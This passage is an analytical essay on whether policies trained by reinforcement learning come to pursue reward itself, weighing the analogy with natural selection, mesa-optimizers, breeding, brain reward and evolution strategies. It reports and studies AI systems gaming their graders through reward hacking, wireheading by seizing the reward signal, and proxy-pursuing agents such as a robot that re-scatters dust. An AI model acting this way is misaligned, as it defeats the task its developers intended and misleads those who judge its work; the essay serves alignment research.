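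Turner doubts that trained policies will be "reward optimizers", which he defines as policies that reliably choose getting reward over doing the task when they can't do both. If a robot like this were rewarded for clearing away trash, it would, given the chance, press the button that issues the reward and leave the trash where it was. The robot need not represent reward in the strict sense, since a habit of pressing the button might be enough. A policy could also represent reward but use that information for some other purpose. Optimizing reward and representing it are still connected, because a policy that kept choosing reward after someone moved the button or replaced it with a lever would need some internal state that tracked reward through the change.

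### The selection argument

With its implicit steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that selecting systems for X always produces systems that pursue X.
2. Natural selection selected organisms for inclusive fitness.
3. Organisms do not, in general, pursue inclusive fitness.
4. The supposition is therefore false.
5. Reinforcement learning selects policies for reward.
6. Without the supposition, this fact does not establish that trained policies pursue reward.

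The argument shows that selection for reward does not by itself imply that a policy represents reward, though the policy may still represent it. Turner says that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward optimizers, selection alone would be too weak to show it. An opponent can also make the weaker claim that policies selected for reward usually represent it. Evolution is then one piece of evidence against that claim, and its weight depends on how closely evolution resembles the training of neural networks.

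Hardly anyone defends the belief that training on a reward always yields a system that pursues that reward, once it is stated outright. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist about AI says that evolution has disproved this belief, which he calls the "naïve mirroring expectation". The optimist answers that the belief sounds really dumb and that she hopes he can talk people out of it. She thinks that particular ways of training lead to particular goals, and that people can learn to predict which.

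### What training selects along with reward

Turner's other argument doesn't depend on biology. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, then selecting for reward selects just as much for reaching the goal. If the goal is also the only red object around, it selects just as much for reaching red objects.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes, where all the doors it meets in training are red. Suppose its reward function returns 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Another function returns 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. As long as doors are the only red things in the mazes, the two functions return the same number after every episode. REINFORCE uses only that number from the reward function, so the parameters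 would change in exactly the same way under either one.

The same holds for a third description of success, "the grader issued a 1". If one policy pursues doors, another red things and a third the grader's output, training of this kind cannot favour any of them over the others. Likewise, before there were beer bottles, selection could not favour male jewel beetles that pursued females over males that pursued shiny brown things.

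Sometimes the environment contains information that would distinguish the candidates, but selection cannot use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and a reward that depends only on the lamp. Anyone who watched the timing could work out that the reward comes from the light. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can, so a process that scores only behaviour will give them the same score.

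All of this depends on the word "always". Suppose that one maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red poster. A policy that heads for red things earns 0.99 on average, while one that heads for doors earns 1.00, so training pushes weakly towards doors. Likewise, if the grader sometimes gives full marks to an agent that has not done the task, a policy that pursues the grader's output can earn more than one that pursues the task. Graders do make such mistakes, and this is one of the better arguments for expecting capable policies to pursue reward.

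### Two runs that end in the same policy

How much of the reward stays in a trained policy can be worked out for the smallest possible case. A policy chooses between actions A and B. It has one parameter, the logit z, which sets the probability p of choosing A:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Choosing A earns a reward R, and choosing B earns nothing. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the REINFORCE update after choosing A is

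Δz = R(1 − p)

Choosing B earns zero reward, so it produces no update. The policy starts at z = 0, so at first it chooses A half the time. The table shows one run in which A earns 1 and another in which A earns 2, counting only the times the policy chose A.

| Times A was chosen | z when R = 1 | p when R = 1 | z when R = 2 | p when R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
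| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 1.89 | 0.87 |

The run with the larger reward needs about 50 choices of A to bring p to 0.99, while the other needs about 100. But both approach the same policy, which chooses A almost every time. Because z encodes only the preference between the two actions, an engineer who inspected the policies at p = 0.99 would find z at about 4.6 in both, and could not tell from it which run had used a reward of 1 and which had used a reward of 2.

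Other algorithms would retain more information about reward. A learner that stores an estimate of each action's reward would end with an estimate for A near 1 in one run and near 2 in the other. Turner therefore limits his argument to policy-gradient methods that do not build a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO, a later relative that developers have often used to train language models. He expects similar conclusions to hold elsewhere.

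The example also has only one parameter, so it could not have represented the grader even if doing so had helped. It shows that the update rule can work without such a representation, but not whether a network with billions of parameters would form one anyway.

Turner gives an informal example for larger networks. A person presses a button, and so issues reward, whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever computations led up to that moment, such as those for recognising trash and grasping it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why it should now want to press the button, because no thought about pressing it has ever come before a reward. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason not to press the button if it understands that doing so would make it care about buttons, and that less trash would then get cleared.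 Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

Reinforcement learning also has convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms arrive at the policy with the most reward. If they applied here, the robot would end up at the button regardless. Turner answers that the theorems require more thorough exploration than any real agent could manage. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and a sensible one will avoid trying the button, just as a sensible person avoids trying cocaine to find out how rewarding it is.

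The story assumes that the robot has no thoughts about reward when training begins. That is plausible for a network that starts from random parameters, but much less so for a language model, as Turner acknowledged in a note he added in 2025.

### Need not, probably will not, cannot

Writers on this subject easily confuse three claims: that a trained policy need not represent or pursue reward, that it probably will not, and that it cannot.

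A single case is enough to establish that trained policies need not represent reward. Turner, Hubinger and colleagues, and both characters in Davis's dialogue accept this claim. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an evocative analogy and, "to some extent, an existence proof", but they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

Turner predicted in 2022 that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning probably will not come to value their reward primarily and for its own sake. He did expect capable agents to care about reward somewhat, as a weaker value that forms after others. The counterevidence he found hardest to dismiss was that many people value something like reward a little, and some value it a great deal. Hubinger and colleagues expect that when training cannot distinguish the intended objective from many others, most policies that do well will be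 pursuing one of the others.

None of these writers claims that a policy cannot pursue reward, and Turner gives an example of how one could come to do so. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward that follows strengthens that thought, and over many meals the person increasingly acts for the sake of reward. Similarly, nothing prevents a person who understands inclusive fitness from trying to maximise it.

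### Two lessons from the same biology

If policies come to pursue something other than reward, it matters a great deal what they pursue, and people who use the argument disagree about what that would be.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which they call mesa-optimizers. By their account, a plant is not trying to achieve anything, whereas a human brain plans for ends other than spreading its genes. They say humans have these other ends partly because pursuing them takes less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Natural selection made stubbed toes hurt, so real children do not need this calculation and their brains are free to plan.

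A hypothetical example shows when training would favour a policy that relies on proxies instead of working out what leads to reward. Suppose a policy guided by proxies fails in 3% of training episodes, those in which following the proxies does not lead to reward. A policy that aims at reward directly must work out what will lead to it each time, and suppose it gets this wrong in 10% of episodes. The proxy policy then scores 0.97 and the other scores 0.90, so training favours the proxy policy. But a more capable policy that aimed at reward directly and erred in only 1% of episodes would score 0.99, and training would favour it instead. Avoiding the need to work out what leads to reward is therefore a good explanation of why simple systems rely on proxies, but it gives less reason to expect very capable systems to do the same.

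A proxy that works well in training can work badly when new options appear. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that values the number of dusty floors it has swept. It cleans very well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust again after each sweep, which it then does to have more dusty floors to sweep.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution as a warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they direct the warning at anyone who thinks that continually selecting friendly AIs must produce friendly AIs. Soares made the argument briefly on the podcast Clearer Thinking, again using the human taste for sugar and fat as the example. What people pursued differed only slightly from what served them in their original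 environment, but the gap became large once technology gave them Oreos and Doritos. He thinks the helpfulness of present AI systems probably won't carry over to the future either.

Turner draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same premise. Researchers had long worried about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and had looked for a reward function that would be safe even if a powerful agent maximised it. Turner argues that much of this effort is misplaced if trained policies do not maximise reward. In his view, designers should think of reward as a schedule of reinforcement and ask which computations it will strengthen.

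The selection argument alone does not support the more reassuring lesson. If a robot is rewarded whenever a camera shows a clean floor, training selects equally for clearing trash and for getting it out of the camera's view. Selection therefore gives no special advantage to the intended goal, just as it gives none to reward. To be reassured, a designer would have to know which of the things that go along with reward a policy is likely to pick up.

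The optimist and the pessimist in Davis's dialogue disagree about whether anyone can know this. The optimist thinks that aliens who had studied early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than the frequencies of their genes. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have done so. He says they could also predict the strange things that today's language models will turn out to care about, but that the optimist cannot.

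The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, looks for encouragement in the proxies that evolution gave people, such as an aversion to rotting smells. Evolution produced this aversion even though only reproductive success counted, so a process that aimed directly at the aversion should have done at least as well. By this reasoning, failures are less informative, because an aim that people lack may not have mattered for fitness. It is hard to choose the aims fairly, because anyone who starts from the desires people actually have and works back to what evolution might have been aiming at will find a success every time.

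### Is fitness what natural selection selects for?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He therefore rejects the premise that organisms were selected for fitness.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and a single gene with a pale and a dark version determines their colour. Thirty-six moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the mixed group and half of the darkest. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

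- The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 45.
- The dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5.
- The pale version's share of the total rises from 0.60 to 0.675.

Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising the moths for fitness. He was breeding them for paleness, and the numbers 45 and 32.5 measure how much he favoured it. The arithmetic stays the same if birds replace the breeder. In England, birds caught fewer pale peppered moths than dark ones until soot blackened some of the cities. They then caught fewer dark ones, and fewer pale ones again once the air became cleaner. On Sotala's description, selection targeted paleness, then darkness, then paleness again.

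If Sotala is right, evolution is a poor example of selecting for X and failing to get X. It selected people to want sex and children, to look after their children, and to want many other things, and they still want them. He denies that contraception marked a sudden break, because people have always weighed children against other goods. Some hunter-gatherer societies limited their families by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded it after 54 of 141 births. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them. Sotala is cautious about reasoning from analogies at all, but he concludes that an AI trained consistently towards one goal might hold to it more firmly than people hold to theirs.

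Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied in a comment on the essay. He agrees that it is imprecise to call fitness evolution's objective, but points out that the traits favoured in nature are not arbitrary. The breeder chooses a colour first and then arranges for moths of that colour to survive. In the wild, the environment comes first, and the favoured colour is whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce in it. The favoured colour changes, but it is always favoured because it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are better described as the target. Gao compares this to training a program by having it play Go against copies of itself. A tactic that wins early in training may lose later, once its opponents have learned to counter it, but the objective is still to win.

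Sotala found the comparison imperfect because the Go program aimed at a winning position all along, whereas people have a mixture of desires, only some of which concern children. He also distinguished two readings of the argument from evolution. He accepted the weaker one, that once a behaviour exists, the reason a process originally favoured it no longer matters, so the behaviour may continue in surroundings where it has quite different results. He rejected the stronger one, that evolution gives us reason to expect behaviour that departs from the original goal beyond recognition. Gao answered that he needs only the weaker reading.

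Sotala's description also supports Turner's conclusion that there is no reason to expect the trash robot to pursue reward. On that description, training selects for clearing trash, and reward measures how strongly it does so. If Sotala is right, though, the robot is more likely to pursue what its designers intended.

### Whether human numbers count as success

Jacob Cannell accepts that fitness was the target but disputes the argument because he thinks evolution hit it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he points to the enormous success of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution produced powerful brains that could in principle have stopped serving reproduction, but the species multiplied. He adds that some people in the past consciously pursued something close to inclusive fitness, citing the ancient command to be fruitful and multiply and noble families' preoccupation with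 bloodlines and legacies.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about the essay, contrasts Cannell's case with Soares's earlier argument that people did not start to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness once they could reason about it. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who took away their good food and told them to calculate their inclusive fitness instead. A commenter on the dialogue sees nothing puzzling in this, since genes can make a great many copies of themselves without building organisms that want them to.

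That comment distinguishes obtaining fitness from pursuing it, which the appeal to human numbers conflates. A large population shows at most that humans obtained a great deal of fitness, which they could have done by following food, sex and affection. Even this overstates what population size shows, because natural selection depends on how variants fare relative to one another within a population. If every human lineage doubled in size, there would be twice as many people, but no variant would gain on any other. The covariance between traits and relative fitness would be zero, so no selection would have occurred.

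Concern for bloodlines is better evidence for Cannell's view. A nobleman who disinherited a son on learning that another man had fathered him was responding to descent itself rather than to the usual cues of kinship, such as having raised the boy, which no longer matched it. This resembles representing one part of fitness in the strict sense, so the selection argument needs the qualified premise that organisms do not *in general* pursue fitness.

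Other evidence suggests that such concern seldom extends to fitness as a whole. Donating sperm or eggs lets people have genetic descendants without raising them, so it would strongly appeal to someone who wanted above all to leave copies of their genes. Many people who know this never consider donating. This is not a failure by Cannell's standard, because he judges the species rather than its individual members. But a claim about what a trained policy represents concerns an individual system, so the behaviour of individuals is more relevant evidence.

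### From existence proof to forecast

None of these disputes threatens the existence proof, because they all concern humans or the proper description of natural selection. *E. coli* swims towards sugar however they are settled. The proof does not even require organisms, because the policy with one logit learned to earn the maximum reward, and its only parameter was a preference for A over B.

The forecast needs a good deal more, and Turner's own argument about equal selection shows why. Imagine that a policy which pursues the task and a policy which pursues reward would behave identically throughout training. The results of training are then equally probable under either hypothesis, and by Bayes' rule

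odds after training = odds before training × 1

Successful training by itself gives no reason to think that a policy pursues the task rather than reward, or the reverse. If task-pursuit was nine times as likely as reward-pursuit before anyone looked at the results, it is still nine times as likely afterwards. Which is more likely depends entirely on the starting odds, meaning how readily a given kind of network, trained in a given way, arrives at one policy or the other.

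One way to estimate those odds is to count the objectives that fit the training data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that there are many, and that only one of them is intended. If twenty fit and all were equally likely, reward would have a 5% chance of being the one learned. But there is no particular reason to think they are equally likely, since networks tend to find simple solutions more easily, and a single idea that covers every task may be simpler than a separate idea for each one.

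Turner noticed this difficulty himself. Suppose training includes a thousand tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets. Training strengthens maze-specific computations only when the agent is in a maze, but it could strengthen a thought such as "do whatever scores well here" on all thousand tasks, if the agent has that thought at all. Turner replied that such training selects just as strongly for policies that simply do each task. That is true, but it doesn't change how likely either kind of policy is.

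A forecast of whether a particular AI system will represent reward must therefore be based on facts about that system: how often its grader rewards something other than the task, how varied its tasks are, and which concepts it had before it first received reward. Bacteria and beetles provide no evidence about the effect of prior concepts, because their ancestors never had a concept of fitness that selection could have strengthened.

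## The view that natural selection differs too much from gradient training

Many critics accept that selection for fitness can produce organisms that do not represent fitness, but deny that this tells us much about AI, because natural selection and gradient training work so differently. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) writes that he is now sceptical of any evolutionary analogy about AI alignment, because the worrying ones seem to fail once he looks at what actually happened in evolution.

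Natural selection and gradient training differ in what they change, how they change it and who sets the conditions. Each difference could weaken the existence proof, or the forecast that trained policies probably will not represent reward, or both, or neither.

### Genomes, brains and weights

Natural selection acts on genes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns from experience. Policy-gradient training has no such intermediate stage, because it directly changes the weights that produce behaviour.

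Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how little of a human brain the genome could spell out. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the shortfall at a factor of a million or more, which is slightly higher than his own figures imply.)

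The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, a constraint that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Critics of the evolution argument see this as one reason people do not pursue fitness. Growth rules could hardly guarantee that every adult would pursue one highly abstract goal, whatever that adult had learned. If selection could never have achieved this, its failure to do so is weak evidence about gradient training, which adjusts billions of weights individually.

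The genome's limited capacity can't explain every case, though. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Identifying one of 302 neurons takes just over 8 bits, so the target of every connection could be listed in about 7 kilobytes. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters and can hold 25 megabytes. Despite this spare capacity, nobody has found anything in the worm that represents fitness, so it still serves as an example of selection producing an organism without such a representation.

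A neural network has more capacity than a genome, which affects the forecast in two opposite ways. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* argues that passing a neural circuit through a small genome favours simple patterns that the brain can reuse. Without this bottleneck, a network has space for a representation of reward that a genome might be unable to specify. But it also has space for thousands of separate habits, one for each kind of task, which makes a single idea that covers them all less necessary. We can't tell from capacity alone which effect is larger.

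### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope's main objection concerns learning within a lifetime. His essay is about the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outpace its training, much as human abilities outpaced biological evolution. He conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection changes the gene pool only slightly in that time. Death then erases everything the brain learned, except what the person passed on through culture. If even one ten-thousandth of that learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

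AI developers do not let a learner take billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small adjustment to the starting point of the next learner. Pope concludes that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

Selection also shapes what people want in two steps. It first shaped the brain's innate reward system, the circuits that make sweetness or warmth reinforce whatever led to it. These circuits then shaped each person's desires through learning. The desire for ice cream departs from fitness because of the first step, as sweetness is no longer a sign of scarce nourishment. The second step worked much as expected, since people ate ice cream, found it rewarding and wanted more. Training a policy on reward involves only the second step. Pope therefore regards the mismatch between fitness and human values as a predictable result of having two levels, and not as evidence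 about training that has only one.

Pope also denies that modern life shows how a trained system behaves in unfamiliar surroundings. Someone who grows up among sweet shops and someone who grows up among hunter-gatherers learn from different experiences from birth, so he counts them as two training runs rather than one system that moved between environments.

This objection holds for the ice cream example but not for the beetle example. The male jewel beetles that Gwynne and Rentz watched trying to mate with beer bottles seem to have been following an instinct. Selection had shaped the response itself before the bottles existed. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders, for instance, hatch ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

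Whether a policy is more like the beetle or the ice-cream eater depends on what its training corresponds to. Zador says it corresponds to both evolution and learning. A network has to acquire everything from its training, including the kinds of things an animal inherits. He suggests that training on labelled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately, or inaccurately, as "supervised learning".

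Engineers can also build the two-level arrangement. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, distinguishes methods that pass on what a learner has learned from methods that pass on only its starting point. His example of the second kind is a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. In a simplified version, each organism inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one pattern brings success. A random string has about one chance in a million of matching it. Partial matches bring no benefit, so selection cannot approach the pattern gradually.

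Learning changes this by letting selection favour strings that start closer to the target. Suppose an organism can vary its string during its life, and each bit flips with probability 0.1. A string with one wrong bit then reaches the target with probability 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.4%. For a string with two wrong bits, the probability is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15%. Each additional correct bit therefore makes success nine times as likely, even though offspring inherit only the starting string.

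Some AI methods, like evolution, have an inner and an outer level of learning. They train a network on a task, use its final performance to adjust the starting weights, and discard what it learned in between. Evolution would be a fairly close comparison for a policy produced this way. But the imbalance in computation between the levels is much smaller. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation for the inner learning than for the outer, compared with a factor of about a billion in evolution. Later researchers matched that method's performance with almost none of the inner learning.

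The two-level objection therefore removes much of the support that the human example gives the forecast. It removes much less of the support from animals that act on instinct, and it does not affect the existence proof.

### Random steps and directed steps

Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, whereas policy-gradient updates on average move the weights in a direction that increases expected reward. In a model with *d* weights, a random direction has an expected squared cosine of 1/*d* with any given direction, including the gradient of expected reward. This is because the squared cosines of the angles between a direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis.

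In a network with a million weights, the typical alignment between a random mutation and the gradient is √(1/1,000,000), or 0.001, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. With a billion weights, it is about 0.00003.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) proves that the useful part of a random mutation, its movement along the gradient, does not shrink as the network grows. Suppose each weight changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Movement along the gradient then also has a standard deviation of 0.01, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. Movement in other directions does grow, so the total length of the change is about 0.01 × √*d*, where *d* is the number of weights. That is 10 for a million weights and about 316 for a billion. An experimenter who tries 30 such changes and keeps the one that moves furthest up the gradient will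 typically move the network about 0.02 in that direction at either size. The theorem assumes that performance varies roughly linearly with the weights nearby. If it does not, the large movement in other directions may harm performance.

In language models, sideways movement often seems to do little harm. Evidence comes from evolution strategies, training methods that make many randomly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) notes that these methods need far fewer copies than researchers had assumed and often match or beat gradient-based reinforcement learning.

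The two kinds of training can reach similar results through different changes to the weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models. Under evolution strategies, the squared distance from the starting weights grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in a random walk. Nearly all dimensions behaved as if movement along them made almost no difference to performance. GRPO moved within a small set of directions that mattered for the task, without this drift.

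It is less clear whether the route affects what a policy pursues. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies were less susceptible than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its grader instead of doing the task. If this result holds generally, it counts against the forecast, because estimates based on organisms would understate how often gradient training produces policies that pursue reward.

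However, the result is only indirect evidence, because a model can exploit its grader by habit, without representing reward. Evolution strategies also imitate natural selection only loosely. They combine the scores of all the copies into one update, whereas natural selection leaves a population of separate individuals, each with its own descendants.

The randomness of mutation does not weaken Turner's argument about policies that always earn the same reward, because neither mutation followed by selection nor REINFORCE can distinguish between them. The two processes may still differ in how easily they reach each policy, which matters for predicting which one will result.

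### When selection amounts to gradient descent

Under some conditions, selection and gradient descent are mathematically equivalent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a single network whose weights all mutate at random at every step. A loss U measures how badly the network performs. A mutation that does not increase the loss always survives. One that increases it by ΔU survives with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection.

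An example with one weight shows why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose that the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the weight, that mutations move the weight up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, and that β = 10. Downward mutations always survive. Upward mutations increase the loss by 0.02, so they survive with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The average movement is

0.5 × (−0.01) + 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.01 ≈ −0.0009

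The weight therefore drifts downhill, although the mutations have no preferred direction. For small mutations with standard deviation σ, the average step is −(βσ²/2)∇U, which is −0.001 in this example. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result in simulations, averaging 1,000 runs of a network with 90 weights and 100 runs of a network with 7,489. The averages closely followed gradient descent, and they conclude that networks trained by the two methods will also generalise in the same way. This conclusion is reasonable for the average network, but life on Earth is a single run. In the example above, each surviving mutation moves the weight about ten times as far as the average drift. When selection was lenient in the simulations, single runs looked very little like gradient descent.

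The mutations also have to be small. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that evolution strategies converge to the gradient if σ, the size of the change to each weight, shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the number of weights *d* grows. The total length of the change is about σ√*d*, so it also shrinks toward zero. Biological mutations need not meet this condition, since a single one can disable a gene.

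Frank goes further and writes natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods as a single law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

- f is the force, usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters.
- M is the metric, which rescales the movement. In natural selection it is the covariance of traits in the population, while in simple gradient descent it is constant.
- b is the bias, which includes momentum carried over from earlier steps.
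- ξ is random noise.

Frank derives the law from the Price equation, which is the covariance equation that Gardner uses plus a term for changes in the traits themselves. But he says the law is a way of dividing change into parts rather than an empirical hypothesis. Bayesian updating also fits it. So the fact that two processes fit the law gives little reason to think that their products will pursue the same kinds of things.

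In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls the correspondence found by Whitelam and colleagues "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists, because its rule for accepting mutations comes from physics rather than population genetics. He also objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary mechanisms could implement them. Grimmer offers his own proof that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, becomes a faithful simulation of evolution if one adds a particular kind of noise to represent genetic drift, the random changes that occur in small populations.

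*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection but not as natural selection, because the gradient biases which variations arise.

Grimmer's proof covers only asexual reproduction. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, and ordinary gradient training has no counterpart to this. The equivalence therefore fits organisms like *E. coli*, which reproduce by dividing, better than it fits tits, beetles and people.

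On balance, these results make the objection from random mutation weaker than the figure of 0.001 suggests, because selection can turn undirected changes into movement along a gradient. The equivalences do not address the first difference, though. None of them shows that a genome that builds a learning brain has the same effect on behaviour as weights that produce behaviour directly.

### Breeders and their dogs

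AI developers choose the training tasks and the grader, whereas nobody sets the conditions of natural selection. In 2026, some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares proposed selective breeding as a closer comparison. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and over thousands of years people have produced dogs that seldom attack their companions. Dogs do not try to maximise their genetic fitness in every possible environment, but nobody thinks breeding failed for that reason. On this view, a model should likewise be judged by whether it behaves as its developers intended, rather than by whether it maximises reward everywhere.

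Breeding also provides new examples for the existence proof. A pedigree dog's fitness increases when a breeder chooses it for breeding, and there is no sign that dogs represent this. Border collies, which people bred to herd sheep, sometimes try to herd children or chase cars. They keep doing this even when it no longer pleases anyone who might breed them.

Dogs are weaker evidence for the forecast than sheep in one respect, because many dogs seek human approval. Approval is still a proxy for the selection criterion, since the person whose approval a dog seeks rarely decides whether it breeds, but it is much closer to that criterion than anything a sheep seeks. When selection depends on somebody's judgement, it may favour systems that pay attention to the judge. The same may be true of language models trained on a grader's ratings of their answers.

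Choosing the criterion does not guarantee a good result either. If breeders select the hens that lay the most eggs, they may favour birds that succeed by bullying the others in their cage. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages of hens by their performance. Annual mortality in his line fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Breeders can correct a problem like this once they see it, but they cannot correct a fault that appears only in conditions they never tested.

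Breeding is still more like natural selection than like gradient training in the other two respects, because it acts on genomes and depends on variation that the breeder did not design. The comparison with breeding leaves the existence proof intact and changes the forecast about reward only slightly. It mainly raises the separate question of how well developers can select for the behaviour they want.

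### Reward within one lifetime

Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison than evolution, although he adds that this is a very low bar. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like brains, also prefers this comparison but does not share Pope's optimism. Both compare the brain's reward signals with the reward in training, and a person's learned values with the trained policy.

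| | Policy-gradient training | Learning in one brain | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights | Connections between neurons | How common genes are |
| What drives the change | Reward that follows actions | Reward signals and errors of prediction | Differences in reproduction |
| Who or what sets the criterion | Developers | Innate brain circuits | The environment |

The comparison is only approximate, because it is unclear what in the brain corresponds to reward. The signal that changes connections may differ from the feeling of pleasure. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry part of this signal and reflect how much better an outcome was than expected, which resembles R − b in REINFORCE. Even so, the comparison lets us ask directly whether animals and people pursue their own reward when they can get it without doing anything useful.

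In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever. With electrodes in certain regions, the rats pressed repeatedly, and in later experiments some pressed thousands of times an hour. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some chose the stimulation even though they were starving. In 1986, doctors described similar behavior in a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain, who stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family.

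These cases show that a learner can come to prefer direct stimulation to almost anything else, but they fit Turner's account as well as they fit the idea that learners seek reward. A rat first presses the lever by accident or with the experimenter's encouragement, without having worked out that the current will be rewarding, and the current then strengthens the habit. Turner's trash-collecting robot would presumably form a similar habit if it hit the reward button by accident during training. He doubts only that the robot would look for the button before then.

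Drugs provide a better test, because people can learn that a drug is intensely rewarding before they try it, and many still never try it. The reward can take over a person's life, but most people who try a drug do not become addicted. A large American survey in the early 1990s estimated that 23% of people who had used heroin, and 17% of those who had used cocaine, had been dependent on it at some point.

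The available alternatives also matter. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and a brief meeting with another rat. The rats nearly always chose the meeting, including rats that had previously taken a lot of methamphetamine. This suggests that direct access to a strong reward need not displace other pursuits, even after an animal has experienced that reward.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they wished, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually write the novel and have the friend. If their answers are sincere, they value something other than the reward these activities bring.

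Felipe De Brigard cast some doubt on this interpretation in 2010. He asked people to imagine already being in such a machine and having the choice to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives outside, 46% chose to stay. Some refusals may therefore express a preference for the life one already has rather than for reality. In any case, answers about imaginary machines are weak evidence of what people would do.

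The comparison with within-lifetime learning supports both sides. People who refuse drugs or the machine show that a reward-trained learner can understand reward without making it the main goal. Addicts and self-stimulating rats show that learners can also come to pursue reward, or something very close to it, and badly neglect everything else. The comparison fits Turner's expectation that capable agents will care about reward somewhat, but it does not show how much a particular policy will care.

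The comparison between brains and policies is also imperfect. A brain keeps learning after it discovers a new source of reward, whereas developers may stop updating a policy before they deploy it. Dopamine also influences an animal's motivation in the moment, while the reward in REINFORCE affects only the update. These differences might make animals more prone than policies to pursue reward. But people grow up with warnings about drugs and seldom have a way to stimulate their brains directly, which may partly explain their restraint.

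### What remains of the existence proof

Defenders of the argument from evolution can accept all of these differences, because one case is enough to show that optimizing for something can produce a system that does not represent it. Small genomes and random mutations may explain why such a case arose, but it still counts as an example. Even severe critics of the argument often accept the weak conclusion that this can happen, but they object to using it to predict the results of AI training.

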